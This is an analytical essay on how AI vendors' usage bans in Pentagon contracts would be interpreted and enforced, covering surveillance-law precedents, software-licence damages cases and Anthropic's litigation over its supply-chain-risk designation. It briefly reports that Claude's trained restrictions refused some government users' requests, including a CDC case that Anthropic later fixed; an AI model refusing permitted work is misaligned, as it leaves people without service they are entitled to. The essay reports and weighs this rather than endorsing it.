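Suppose a military command is planning to send troops to Denver. It has bought phone location data from a data broker that identifies each phone by a code number, without names. A planner asks the model which phones were outside the federal courthouse during Saturday's demonstration and where each one spends the night. The command is not an intelligence agency, so the exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies does not apply.

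| Words in the March text | Reading that permits the query | Reading that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | The ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal | The ban applies in addition to the law |
| "intentionally", "deliberate" | The planner's aim is to protect troops | The planner meant to look up these people, for whatever reason |
| "domestic surveillance" | Surveillance means collecting data, and the command already has it | Surveillance means watching people by any method |
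| "U.S. persons and nationals" | The file lists phones, and nobody knows whose they are | Nearly everyone at a demonstration in Denver is a US person |
| "tracking", "monitoring" | Both require observation over time, and this is one query | Reconstructing a person's movements is tracking |
| "procurement or use" | A use counts only if it is tracking, surveillance or monitoring | Searching purchased data is a use of it |
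| "personal or identifiable information" | The file contains no names | A phone's overnight location identifies its owner |
| "the Department understands" | The department stated its opinion and may change it | Both parties accepted this meaning |

The first row could decide the whole case. Jain and Amodei both say the law lets the government buy such data and analyse it with AI. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States* required a warrant for location records held by a phone company, and Astral Codex Ten treats some location data as an exception for that reason. But according to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has reviewed them. The department would therefore call the query lawful, and the vendor would lose if the ban covers only illegal surveillance.

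The vendor has a strong reply, because courts try to give every part of a contract some effect. The department already regarded buying commercial data as legal, so the reference to such data would have almost no effect if the ban covered only what the law already prohibits.

The intent words do little to help the planner, who asked about people in an American city. They matter more when Americans' data is collected as a by-product. Laperruque describes how US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military received the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. Criminal law ranks states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, and courts often place "intentionally" near the top. On that reading, the ban would not cover careless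 or reckless surveillance.

"Surveillance" is the most useful word for the department. Laperruque reports that the government has long applied it only to the collection of data, so a later search for a named American does not count. Officials have also defined "collect" narrowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, a director of national intelligence denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans because officials reserved the word for querying a database. Using both definitions, officials can gather data without calling it collection and then search it without calling it surveillance.

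The words "tracking" and "monitoring" may close this gap, since the laws cited in the clause do not generally define them. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, warned that the department could say both words require persistence over time. *Carpenter* helps the vendor because the government in that case had obtained records of past movements, and the Court compared the result to "near perfect surveillance". The March text cites the Fourth Amendment, so a judge could reasonably use *Carpenter*, a Fourth Amendment case, to interpret its terms.

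The published contract language does not define "personal or identifiable information," though a definition would have been easy to supply. GSA's March draft took its definition of personal information from Circular A-130, a White House budget office document, which covers data that can identify someone when combined with other information. That would include a phone's overnight location. As for whether the phone's owner is a US person, the NSA's own procedures under Section 702 presume that a person in the United States is one unless there is evidence to the contrary.

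Carson also imagined a hostile government lawyer asking why the text uses "the Department understands" instead of a plain prohibition. But the sentence begins with "For the avoidance of doubt", and a judge would probably be reluctant to let the department abandon a meaning it had put in writing to reassure the other side.

An independent judge would probably find that the Denver query broke the ban. The vendor's position is still weaker than that suggests, because it has to win on several points and the department needs to win on only one. Suppose the vendor has an 80% chance of winning each of four points: the role of existing law, intent, tracking, and whether the phones belong to US persons. If the points were independent, its chance of winning all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A judge who accepts one of the vendor's arguments is likely to accept others, so its real chance would be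 higher. But if the vendor would lose as much from a wrongful termination as it would gain from a rightful one, it needs a chance above 50% to justify terminating.

A small change to the query would greatly weaken the vendor's position. If the planner asked which phones anywhere in the file had been near a suspected foreign agent's phone, the stated target would be a foreigner, and any Americans in the results would be incidental.

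### Whether the law in the contract can change

A contract can refer to a law as it stands on a fixed date or as later amended. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. The company's head of national security partnerships said it intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing.

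The published wording gives this claim limited support. Only Directive 3000.09 is cited with a date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in the statutes' names do not identify a version. FISA dates from 1978, but Congress added Section 702 in 2008, and nobody supposes that the contract means the 1978 version. "Applicable" most naturally means applicable when the department uses the system. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical of OpenAI's interpretation, and Jain told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing its policies.

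OpenAI has some legal support for reading the contract's references to law as fixed at the date of signature. In *Von Hoffman v. City of Quincy* (1866), the Supreme Court said that the laws in force when parties make a contract are part of that contract. OpenAI also published its interpretation as soon as it announced the deal. If the department never objected, a court might treat that silence as evidence of what both sides meant. One sentence in the contract fixing every reference to the date of signature would have been much safer.

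Tying the contract to the law as it stood on a fixed date would leave two problems. If Congress later tightened surveillance law, the new statute would bind the department, but OpenAI's contractual limit would stay at the old level. Officials could also change how they interpret the older text.

### How officials have read similar words

In 2006, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". When Congress renewed the law that March, the Justice Department presented relevance as a safeguard in a fact sheet. Within months, the department persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to approve orders for the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. It argued that the whole database was relevant because investigators needed all of it to find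 the few records that mattered.

Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme to the public in 2013. In January 2014 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that Section 215 gave the programme no viable legal foundation. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Weeks later, Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires the government to name a specific person, account or similar term when it asks for records. The Act replaced a vague adjective, "relevant", with a requirement that a court can check. "Unconstrained" in OpenAI's February text is vague in the same way.

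Section 702 is closer to the March text because it also depends on intent. The government may not "intentionally target" Americans or anyone known to be in the United States. Officials read "target" to mean the person whose account they select. If a foreign target writes to an American, the government acquires the message, may keep it under certain rules, and may later search for it using the American's name. In a 2011 opinion, the surveillance court found that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under this section, including tens of thousands of purely domestic ones. It ruled that the procedures for one type of collection violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and the NSA changed them. In the same opinion, the court allowed the agency to search some of what it had collected for Americans' communications.

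Courts have largely accepted the government's reading of "target". The oversight board found in 2014 that the core of the programme was lawful, though it thought the searches for Americans and the scale of incidental collection came close to the constitutional limit. Judges have been less willing to accept that searching data the government already holds is legally insignificant. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), an appeals court held that such searches need their own Fourth Amendment analysis. In December 2024 the trial judge in that case found that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated the Amendment, but still allowed the evidence. A proposal to require warrants for such searches in general had failed in the House on a tied vote earlier that year. A contract that combines "intentionally" with a reference to FISA therefore makes it easier for the department to use a reading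 of intent that courts have mostly accepted.

The third case is the interrogation of terrorism suspects. Federal law defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, advised that physical pain was "severe" only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. It also advised that an interrogator who knew he would cause such pain lacked specific intent if causing it was not his "precise objective". A similar reading of "deliberate tracking" would allow an analyst to run a query he knew would track Americans if he ran it for another purpose.

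The office withdrew the memo in 2004 after it leaked. That December it issued a replacement, in which it rejected the organ-failure standard and the earlier treatment of intent. But the office said in a footnote that it had reviewed its other opinions on detainees and did not believe their conclusions would change. In 2005 it again approved waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation. Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment at the end of that year, but in 2007 the office found that extended sleep deprivation could still be lawful. President Obama told officials in 2009 not to rely on these opinions, and in 2015 Congress limited interrogators across the government to the techniques in the Army's field manual.

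These cases show that the government's lawyers can defend a very narrow reading for years without the public knowing. Critics chose them because they went badly, so they are not evidence of how often officials stretch a legal term. Laperruque observes that executive officials treated the Office of Legal Counsel's discredited opinions as law until they were revoked. An AI vendor would face a similar problem if the department secretly adopted its own interpretation of "intentionally", and the vendor would have no oversight board or surveillance court to review its contract.

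## What courts award when the government exceeds a licence

Suppose the vendor in the Denver example learns of the query and thinks it can prove a breach. It could suspend the account and ask a judge for an injunction if the customer were another company, but it will usually have to keep supplying the system to a federal agency while it pursues a claim for money.

### From complaint to judgment

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure for disputes over ordinary procurement contracts. The vendor sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency, so the agency accused of the breach rules on it first. The officer has 60 days to decide or, on a claim above $100,000, to say when a decision will come. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If it does neither,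 the officer's decision becomes final.

Only the party that holds the contract can use this procedure. A developer whose model reaches the agency through an integrator or reseller normally has to persuade that company to bring the claim. A 2024 Federal Circuit decision may offer developers a way to bring claims themselves. Avue Technologies, which had sold software to the Food and Drug Administration through a reseller, argued that its own licence terms made it a party to the contract. The court held that a board must hear this argument but did not decide whether it was right.

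The standard disputes clause says that the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance" while the dispute continues. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* applies this to Google, whose employees demanded that it cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used machine learning to label drone footage. If the standard clause applied, Google could not have stopped work even if it had found that the Pentagon was in breach. Stopping would also have damaged its past-performance record, which officials consult when awarding later contracts.

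The basic clause covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, which federal rules distinguish from breach claims that no other clause can resolve. A vendor could argue that a serious breach of a usage prohibition is the second kind, so it may stop work as it could under ordinary contract law. But an alternate version of the clause covers both kinds, and the Pentagon can choose it when it considers continued performance vital to national security. A vendor that wrongly stops work may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

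### Why courts rarely order an agency to stop

The Tucker Act lets companies sue the United States for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. The court can issue injunctions when a company challenges the award of a contract, but generally not to make an agency keep a promise. Under the Contract Disputes Act, it can also declare what a contract means. A vendor could therefore get a ruling on what "deliberate tracking" means before risking a termination, but the court can refuse to rule if it thinks damages would be an adequate remedy later.

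Federal district courts can order agencies to obey the law, but most have held that the Tucker Act prevents them from ordering the government to perform a contract. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), an appeals court let a company seek an injunction to stop the Coast Guard from releasing the company's technical data, because its rights in the data did not come from its contract. Anthropic could seek court orders in 2026 because it was challenging its exclusion as unlawful, but a vendor enforcing a usage prohibition usually has only the right its contract gives it.

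A vendor cannot use copyright law to get an injunction against the government. Under section 1498(b) of Title 28 of the US Code, a suit for damages in the Court of Federal Claims is "the exclusive action" for copyright infringement by the government. The same rule applies when a contractor infringes with the government's authorization or consent, so the vendor cannot get an injunction against the integrator either.

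Many forbidden uses would not infringe copyright. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a ban on bots that play the game World of Warcraft automatically, an appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A player who used a bot had therefore broken only a contract. An agency that sends prompts to a model on the vendor's servers does not copy the model. The vendor has a better argument if the agency runs the model on its own machines, but it would still have to show that the forbidden use involved unlicensed copying.

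### How the government can avoid or limit liability

A standard clause lets the government terminate a contract for convenience. The vendor receives payment for completed work and some of its costs, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. The vendor generally has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion to challenge the termination, which is hard. Termination does not erase an earlier breach, but it gives the agency an inexpensive way to drop a vendor that complains about one.

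The government can also change the law. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it does not owe contract damages when its own public and general act as a sovereign prevents it from performing. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of government silk lost money because a wartime railway embargo delayed the shipment and the price fell. The Supreme Court denied the buyer's claim because the embargo was a general measure.

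*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limited this defence. In the 1980s, regulators had persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by letting the buyers count an intangible asset, "supervisory goodwill", towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the government was liable. Justice Souter's lead opinion read the contracts as promises to cover the institutions' losses if the law changed, a reading that left Congress free to change it. Glendale Federal, one of the three plaintiffs, eventually won about $381 million.

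*Winstar* would help a vendor whose contract held the government to surveillance law as it stood at signing. If Congress later loosened that law, the vendor could claim damages, provided the contract clearly put the risk of such a change on the government, but the new surveillance could still go ahead. The government would have a stronger defence if the change came from a general surveillance statute than if it came from an order aimed at cancelling its own promises to AI vendors.

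Secrecy may prevent a court from deciding the case. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy and two contractors blamed each other for the failure of a stealth aircraft project. The contractors said the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but courts could not test this without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit, and neither could recover from the other. If a vendor's deployment is classified, courts could similarly decline to decide even a good claim.

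### Whether the vendor can leave

OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". Washington Technology notes that the company has not disclosed the provisions on notice, disputes, or the government's chance to correct a breach, which determine how useful that right is.

In many federal purchases, the vendor cannot rely on its standard right to terminate. Agencies accept commercial software licences only to the extent that the terms are consistent with federal law. Since 2018, a clause in General Services Administration contracts has also overridden parts of vendors' standard terms. It forbids a vendor to revoke, suspend or terminate the government's rights on its own initiative unless the government contract allows it. A vendor can still negotiate a right to suspend, but that right has to be in the government contract and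 not just in the vendor's usage policy.

An Other Transaction agreement gives the parties more freedom over these terms:

| Rule | Ordinary procurement contract | Other Transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contract Disputes Act procedure | Applies automatically | Does not apply, but the parties can copy it |
| Duty to keep performing during a dispute | Standard clause | Must be negotiated |
| Government termination for convenience | Standard clause, and courts may read it in if it is missing | Must be negotiated |
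| Vendor's right to suspend or terminate | Restricted by standard clauses | Must be negotiated |
| Damages in the Court of Federal Claims | Available | Probably available if the agreement contemplates money damages |
| Damages as the only copyright remedy | Applies | Applies |
| Sovereign acts defence | Applies, though the contract can allocate the risk | Applies, though the agreement can allocate the risk |
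| Agreed damages | Must be negotiated | Must be negotiated |

A vendor could lose a suit over a breached usage prohibition if the agreement does not contemplate money damages. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a federal employee claimed that the government had broken a promise to keep a mediation confidential. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because nothing in the agreement suggested that a breach of confidentiality would lead to money damages. The government could make the same argument about a promise not to conduct surveillance, so an Other Transaction agreement should state that the vendor can recover money for a breach.

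### Bitmanagement and the missing user counts

Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program that let Navy staff view their bases in 3D. The Navy bought one licence in 2006 for $990, 100 in 2008 for $30,000, and 18 in 2012 for $5,490 (Judge O'Malley, *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, 2021). Each Bitmanagement licence normally covered one computer.

The Navy had trouble managing licences this way and proposed a floating licence, which would let it install the program widely as long as only a limited number of people ran it at once. A tool called Flexera would track when someone opened or closed a copy, and its server would block new users once all the licences were in use. Bitmanagement agreed by email, but the two sides never signed a contract setting out the whole arrangement.

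In July 2013 the Navy began installing Bitmanagement's software across its network. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, Judge Damich (2022) counted 429,604 copies on the network, while the Navy had 38 licences for that version. The software consisted of a desktop program and a browser plugin. Flexera, the tracking software, never covered the plugin, and the Navy disabled tracking of the desktop program in 2015.

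Bitmanagement sued in 2016. The trial court ruled for the Navy in 2019, finding that the company's emails and conduct had given the Navy an implied licence to install the program everywhere. In 2021 the Federal Circuit agreed that there was a licence, but held that it depended on the Navy using Flexera. According to Arnold & Porter's *Fed. Circ. Ruling Establishes Framework for Gov't IP Disputes* (2021), the government had argued that monitoring was only a covenant, a promise whose breach leads at most to a contract claim. The court called monitoring a condition of the licence because it saw no other plausible reason for Bitmanagement to allow mass copying free of charge. The Navy's copying therefore infringed, whether or not too many people had used the program at once.

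In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, Bitmanagement first claimed $155.4 million, based on 600,000 copies at $259 each. The trial court awarded $154,400, plus compensation for delay. On its latest appeal, Bitmanagement sought $85,913,400, or $200 for each of 429,567 infringing copies. The Federal Circuit affirmed the trial court's award in January 2025, in an opinion by Judge Stark.

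Damich had calculated the award by asking what licence the parties would have agreed on in July 2013, a method called a hypothetical negotiation. He concluded that the Navy would have bought 597 more single-computer licences at $200 each and 100 floating licences at $350 each.

The figure of 597 came from the logs of SPIDERS 3D, the Navy platform that used the program. They showed 224 users in one year and 187 in the next. The Navy had no logs for the first year of the infringement, so Damich used 224 for that year too. This gave 635 users, from which he subtracted the 38 existing licences. The Navy had never tracked use outside the platform, but its witnesses knew of no demand for such use.

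The Navy thus benefited from incomplete records even though it had broken the duty to keep count. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts against the infringer, but Stark noted that Bitmanagement had offered no usage estimate of its own. It also had not put a price on the convenience of having the program on so many machines. Besides metering, the award was low because Bitmanagement's revenue had roughly halved in 2013 and Damich thought the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. He suggested that he might have awarded more if he had been free to count copies.

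### How an agency destroyed the evidence in 4DD

4DD sold the Defense Department software called TETRA, which lets separate medical-record systems share data. The 2013 licence covered 64 processor cores and 50 user seats, and allowed one backup copy. TETRA could report each new installation to 4DD, but the department required the company to disable this feature because it posed a security risk on government networks. 4DD then had to rely on the department to monitor its own compliance, much as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

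On August 29, 2014, 4DD complained that the agency was using 68 more cores than its licence allowed, and the agency agreed to a count. According to Judge Bruggink's opinion in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2019), the project's chief engineer ordered contractors to delete copies from the agency's test centre because of "a license issue" while officials were telling 4DD that they were still counting. In December the agency reported 64 cores there. The official who managed the licence later testified that she had "no idea" how many were in use, and that 64 was simply the number the agency had originally paid for.

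The parties settled in March 2015 for 168 extra cores, at a cost of about $1.7 million. 4DD sued that August. A month later, contractors shredded the test centre's hard drives, even though the Justice Department had already told the Defense Department to preserve evidence. The agency later erased project laptops, one as late as August 2017.

The government argued that the deleted copies did not matter because they had not worked. 4DD could not disprove this because the copies were gone. Bruggink called the government's effort to preserve evidence "inexcusably shoddy". He presumed that an accurate count of the copies on the test centre's servers would have hurt the government, and drew a similar inference from the erased laptops. He drew no such inference from the shredded drives, because he attributed their loss to negligence, and he refused to give 4DD an automatic win. The sanctions came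 to about $1.1 million.

According to Crowell & Moring's *Thank you . . . for trusting us!* (2022), the government also argued that 4DD had given up any claim for more copies when it settled. The court let the case continue. After a trial, it found that the government had exceeded the licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 seats, whereas 4DD had originally complained about 68 cores.

At the agreed or advertised prices, the excess would have cost between $3 billion and $5 billion. The trial court instead based damages on a hypothetical negotiation and awarded $12,683,065.86. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved that method but vacated the award in part. Judge Hughes (2026), in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States*, found two errors. The trial court had weakened 4DD's position in the hypothetical negotiation by considering the government's later cancellation of the project. It had also added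 $150,000 for wilful infringement, although the government does not owe punitive damages under section 1498. The case returned to the trial court for a new calculation, which could raise the award or leave it unchanged. Lyskawa (2026), in *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, reported in September that 4DD had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The law firm Wiley warned software companies in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that even massive over-copying by the government will not automatically entitle them to contract rates. The agency should have begun preserving evidence when 4DD complained, because a reasonable party would then have expected a lawsuit. An AI vendor that suspects misuse should therefore send a written complaint immediately. Unlike 4DD, however, a vendor that cannot see prompts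 may never learn enough to complain.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Bitmanagement and 4DD were both owed licence fees, so a judge could ask what a larger licence would have cost. This hypothetical negotiation works badly for a surveillance ban because it assumes that the vendor would have sold the right at some price, and Anthropic was refusing to sell it. If a court priced the Denver query as ordinary use of the model, the award might be a few cents.

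Contract damages compensate the vendor for its own loss. The vendor might lose staff or customers after a scandal, but it would have to prove that the breach caused those losses and that they were foreseeable. Without that proof, it might receive only a token sum. The demonstrators whose movements the military reconstructed would suffer most of the harm, but they are not parties to the contract. The contract could name such people as intended beneficiaries, which might let them sue, but they would first have to find out about the query.

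### Agreeing on damages in advance

The parties can reduce this problem by setting a sum for each breach in the contract, which lawyers call liquidated damages. The vendor then doesn't have to prove how much it lost. The clause also shows that the parties expected a breach to lead to payment, which answers the objection in *Higbie*. Federal contracts commonly use these clauses to charge contractors for late work, so an AI vendor would have to persuade an agency to accept one that charges the government.

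A court will enforce the sum only if it is a reasonable forecast of a loss that is hard to measure. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the government charged a supplier of dried eggs for late inspections, although the eggs were ready when it wanted them shipped. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the charge because that kind of delay could not have caused a loss. A vendor should therefore record how it reached its figure, such as the cost of an investigation and the business it expects to lose. It cannot include harm suffered by the demonstrators. A single large sum for every breach, whether it involves one query or a million, would look like a penalty.

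The amount also needs a cap. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and an unlimited charge per query could violate it. A cap makes the promise easier to defend, but the agency then knows the most that misuse can cost.

If the agreed sum is $2 million per breach, and the chances of detection and of a ruling for the vendor are each one half, the expected cost of a forbidden query is $500,000. An agency that values the information more than that may treat the agreed sum as the price of making the query. The contract should say that payment does not make the use permissible or affect the vendor's right to suspend access.

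## The Anthropic rulings and the argument over who should set the limits

A claim for damages depends on the government having accepted a prohibition and then broken it. Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk instead concern what the government may do to a vendor that insists on a prohibition.

### One dispute under two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes for his formal designations of March 3. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence work or commanding troops. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads generally a similar power. Companies can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic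 had to bring two cases.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
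| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | Anthropic lost 2–1 on September 25 |

An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary, but it is certainly a person.

Hegseth's first announcement went much further than either statute, since it told defence contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later gave the California court a narrower account of section 3252, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. The Justice Department said they could even use it under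 a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether Anthropic met the definition in section 3252, whether the government had punished it for its speech, and whether it had received a fair hearing.

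The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company was a supply chain risk because its terms gave it an "operational veto." Lin disagreed because Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at openly stated terms. The government also had no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

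The government also changed its account of the danger. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In a declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of a corrupted update. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the department tests each new model before deciding whether to use it.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead.

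On free speech, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument because the two restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael had also written in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also found that it had violated due process, because Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

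Anthropic lost one claim, that President Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Lin also left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling therefore protects a vendor from punishment for speaking about its terms, but does not require the government to buy on those terms.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of punitive measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, and few vendors would risk that much to enforce one clause.

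### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with court control over how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The opinion gave two main reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation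 had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had considered similar incidents and found little evidence against Anthropic. The refusals she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin was looking for signs of an adversary planning sabotage, while the majority asked whether the department could reasonably doubt the product, which is a much easier test for the government to meet.

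The judges' disagreement over free speech is harder to attribute to the difference between the statutes. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting stricter AI regulation. It also rejected the due process claim, because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and a fair chance to contest them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026). They report that the majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

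On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, an industry association, warned of new uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

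The request was apparently still undecided on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, especially since full-court rehearings are rare.

### Shut-off and monitoring as security risks

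The majority accepted that a vendor's influence over its own model can be a security risk. It described influence through training, which shapes a model before delivery, and did not mention remote shut-off in the summary of its reasons.

A remote shut-off, which a vendor needs to stop a breach, would fit section 4713 more easily than training does, because the definition covers manipulation that would "deny" or "disrupt" the use of a product. Monitoring, which a vendor needs to detect a breach, could raise a similar objection, since the definition also covers extracting data and surveillance. In California, Anthropic benefited from having neither tool. A company that negotiates for both may be better able to enforce its prohibition but less able to defend itself against a designation.

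Not every such control will lead to exclusion. OpenAI says the department let it keep control of its safety stack, but OpenAI had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes". The department seems to have objected more to control by a vendor that might refuse a lawful mission than to vendor control itself.

A contract can make it harder for the department to justify exclusion. It could specify exactly what the monitor records and who may read those records, and require notice and an outside ruling before any suspension. It could also guarantee time to move to another model. To exclude a supplier, an agency head must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and an agreed transition would be an obvious example of such a measure. Disclosing restrictions may not be enough on its own, because Anthropic had disclosed both of its restrictions.

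Vague drafting also hurt Anthropic, because the majority counted the department's uncertainty about the overseas operation as evidence of risk. A clearer prohibition might have prevented that argument, but it would not have protected Anthropic if the department was determined to exclude any company that rejected "all lawful uses".

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth also threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. The Act lets the president require a company to accept orders that are necessary for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalties are only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

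The Act clearly lets the government buy a product that a company already sells ahead of other customers, but it is much less clear whether the government can change the product or its terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that Anthropic already varied its terms for the military, so it had no regular terms on this point. The government could also have relied on the Act's allocation power, which Congress wrote more broadly.

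An order to remove restrictions from the contract would have been easier to defend than an order to retrain Claude, because retraining would require Anthropic to have its staff build something new, not just to allow a use it had restricted. Anthropic might also have claimed that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court has ruled on these arguments. His threat to invoke it mainly helped Anthropic, because Lin, like Amodei, thought the threat was inconsistent with treating the company as a danger.

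### Three answers to who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is that limits on the military should be set by people who answer to voters. Voters choose the president and the Congress that funds the military and writes the laws that govern it, and they can vote both out, but they have no such power over the head of an AI company. If every supplier could exclude lawful missions, the military's options would depend on which company had won a contract, and commanders might discover the limits during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, but a commander could reasonably object to having to call a company for an exception.

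This argument justifies buying from someone else, but not trying to stop unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic. The argument also depends on voters and Congress knowing what the military does, and a classified deployment hides much of that from them.

Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Surveillance law developed when following a person took officers and time, which limited how many people the government could follow. AI removes that limit without any change in the law. Amodei told the department that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also presented both restrictions partly as judgements about reliability, which a developer can make because it knows how its model fails. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which fits its claim that it was declining a sale,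 not commanding the army.

The right to decline is a strong argument before a sale, but it becomes weaker once the military depends on the product, because withdrawal then affects operations already under way. A company's restrictions also last only as long as its leaders want and can afford them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

Tillipman and others argue that rules of this importance belong in public law. A statute would bind the government whichever vendor it used, and legislators would have to defend it in public. Anthropic could accept most of this, since it also supports more regulation. But a vendor that waits for Congress to act supplies the surveillance in the meantime. It could insist on a contractual ban instead, though the ban would cover only that vendor, which may lose its government business as a result.

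The case for public law is the strongest of the three on who should make the final decision, but it does not imply that a vendor must sell its product for any use Congress has not yet banned.

### What Congress has before it

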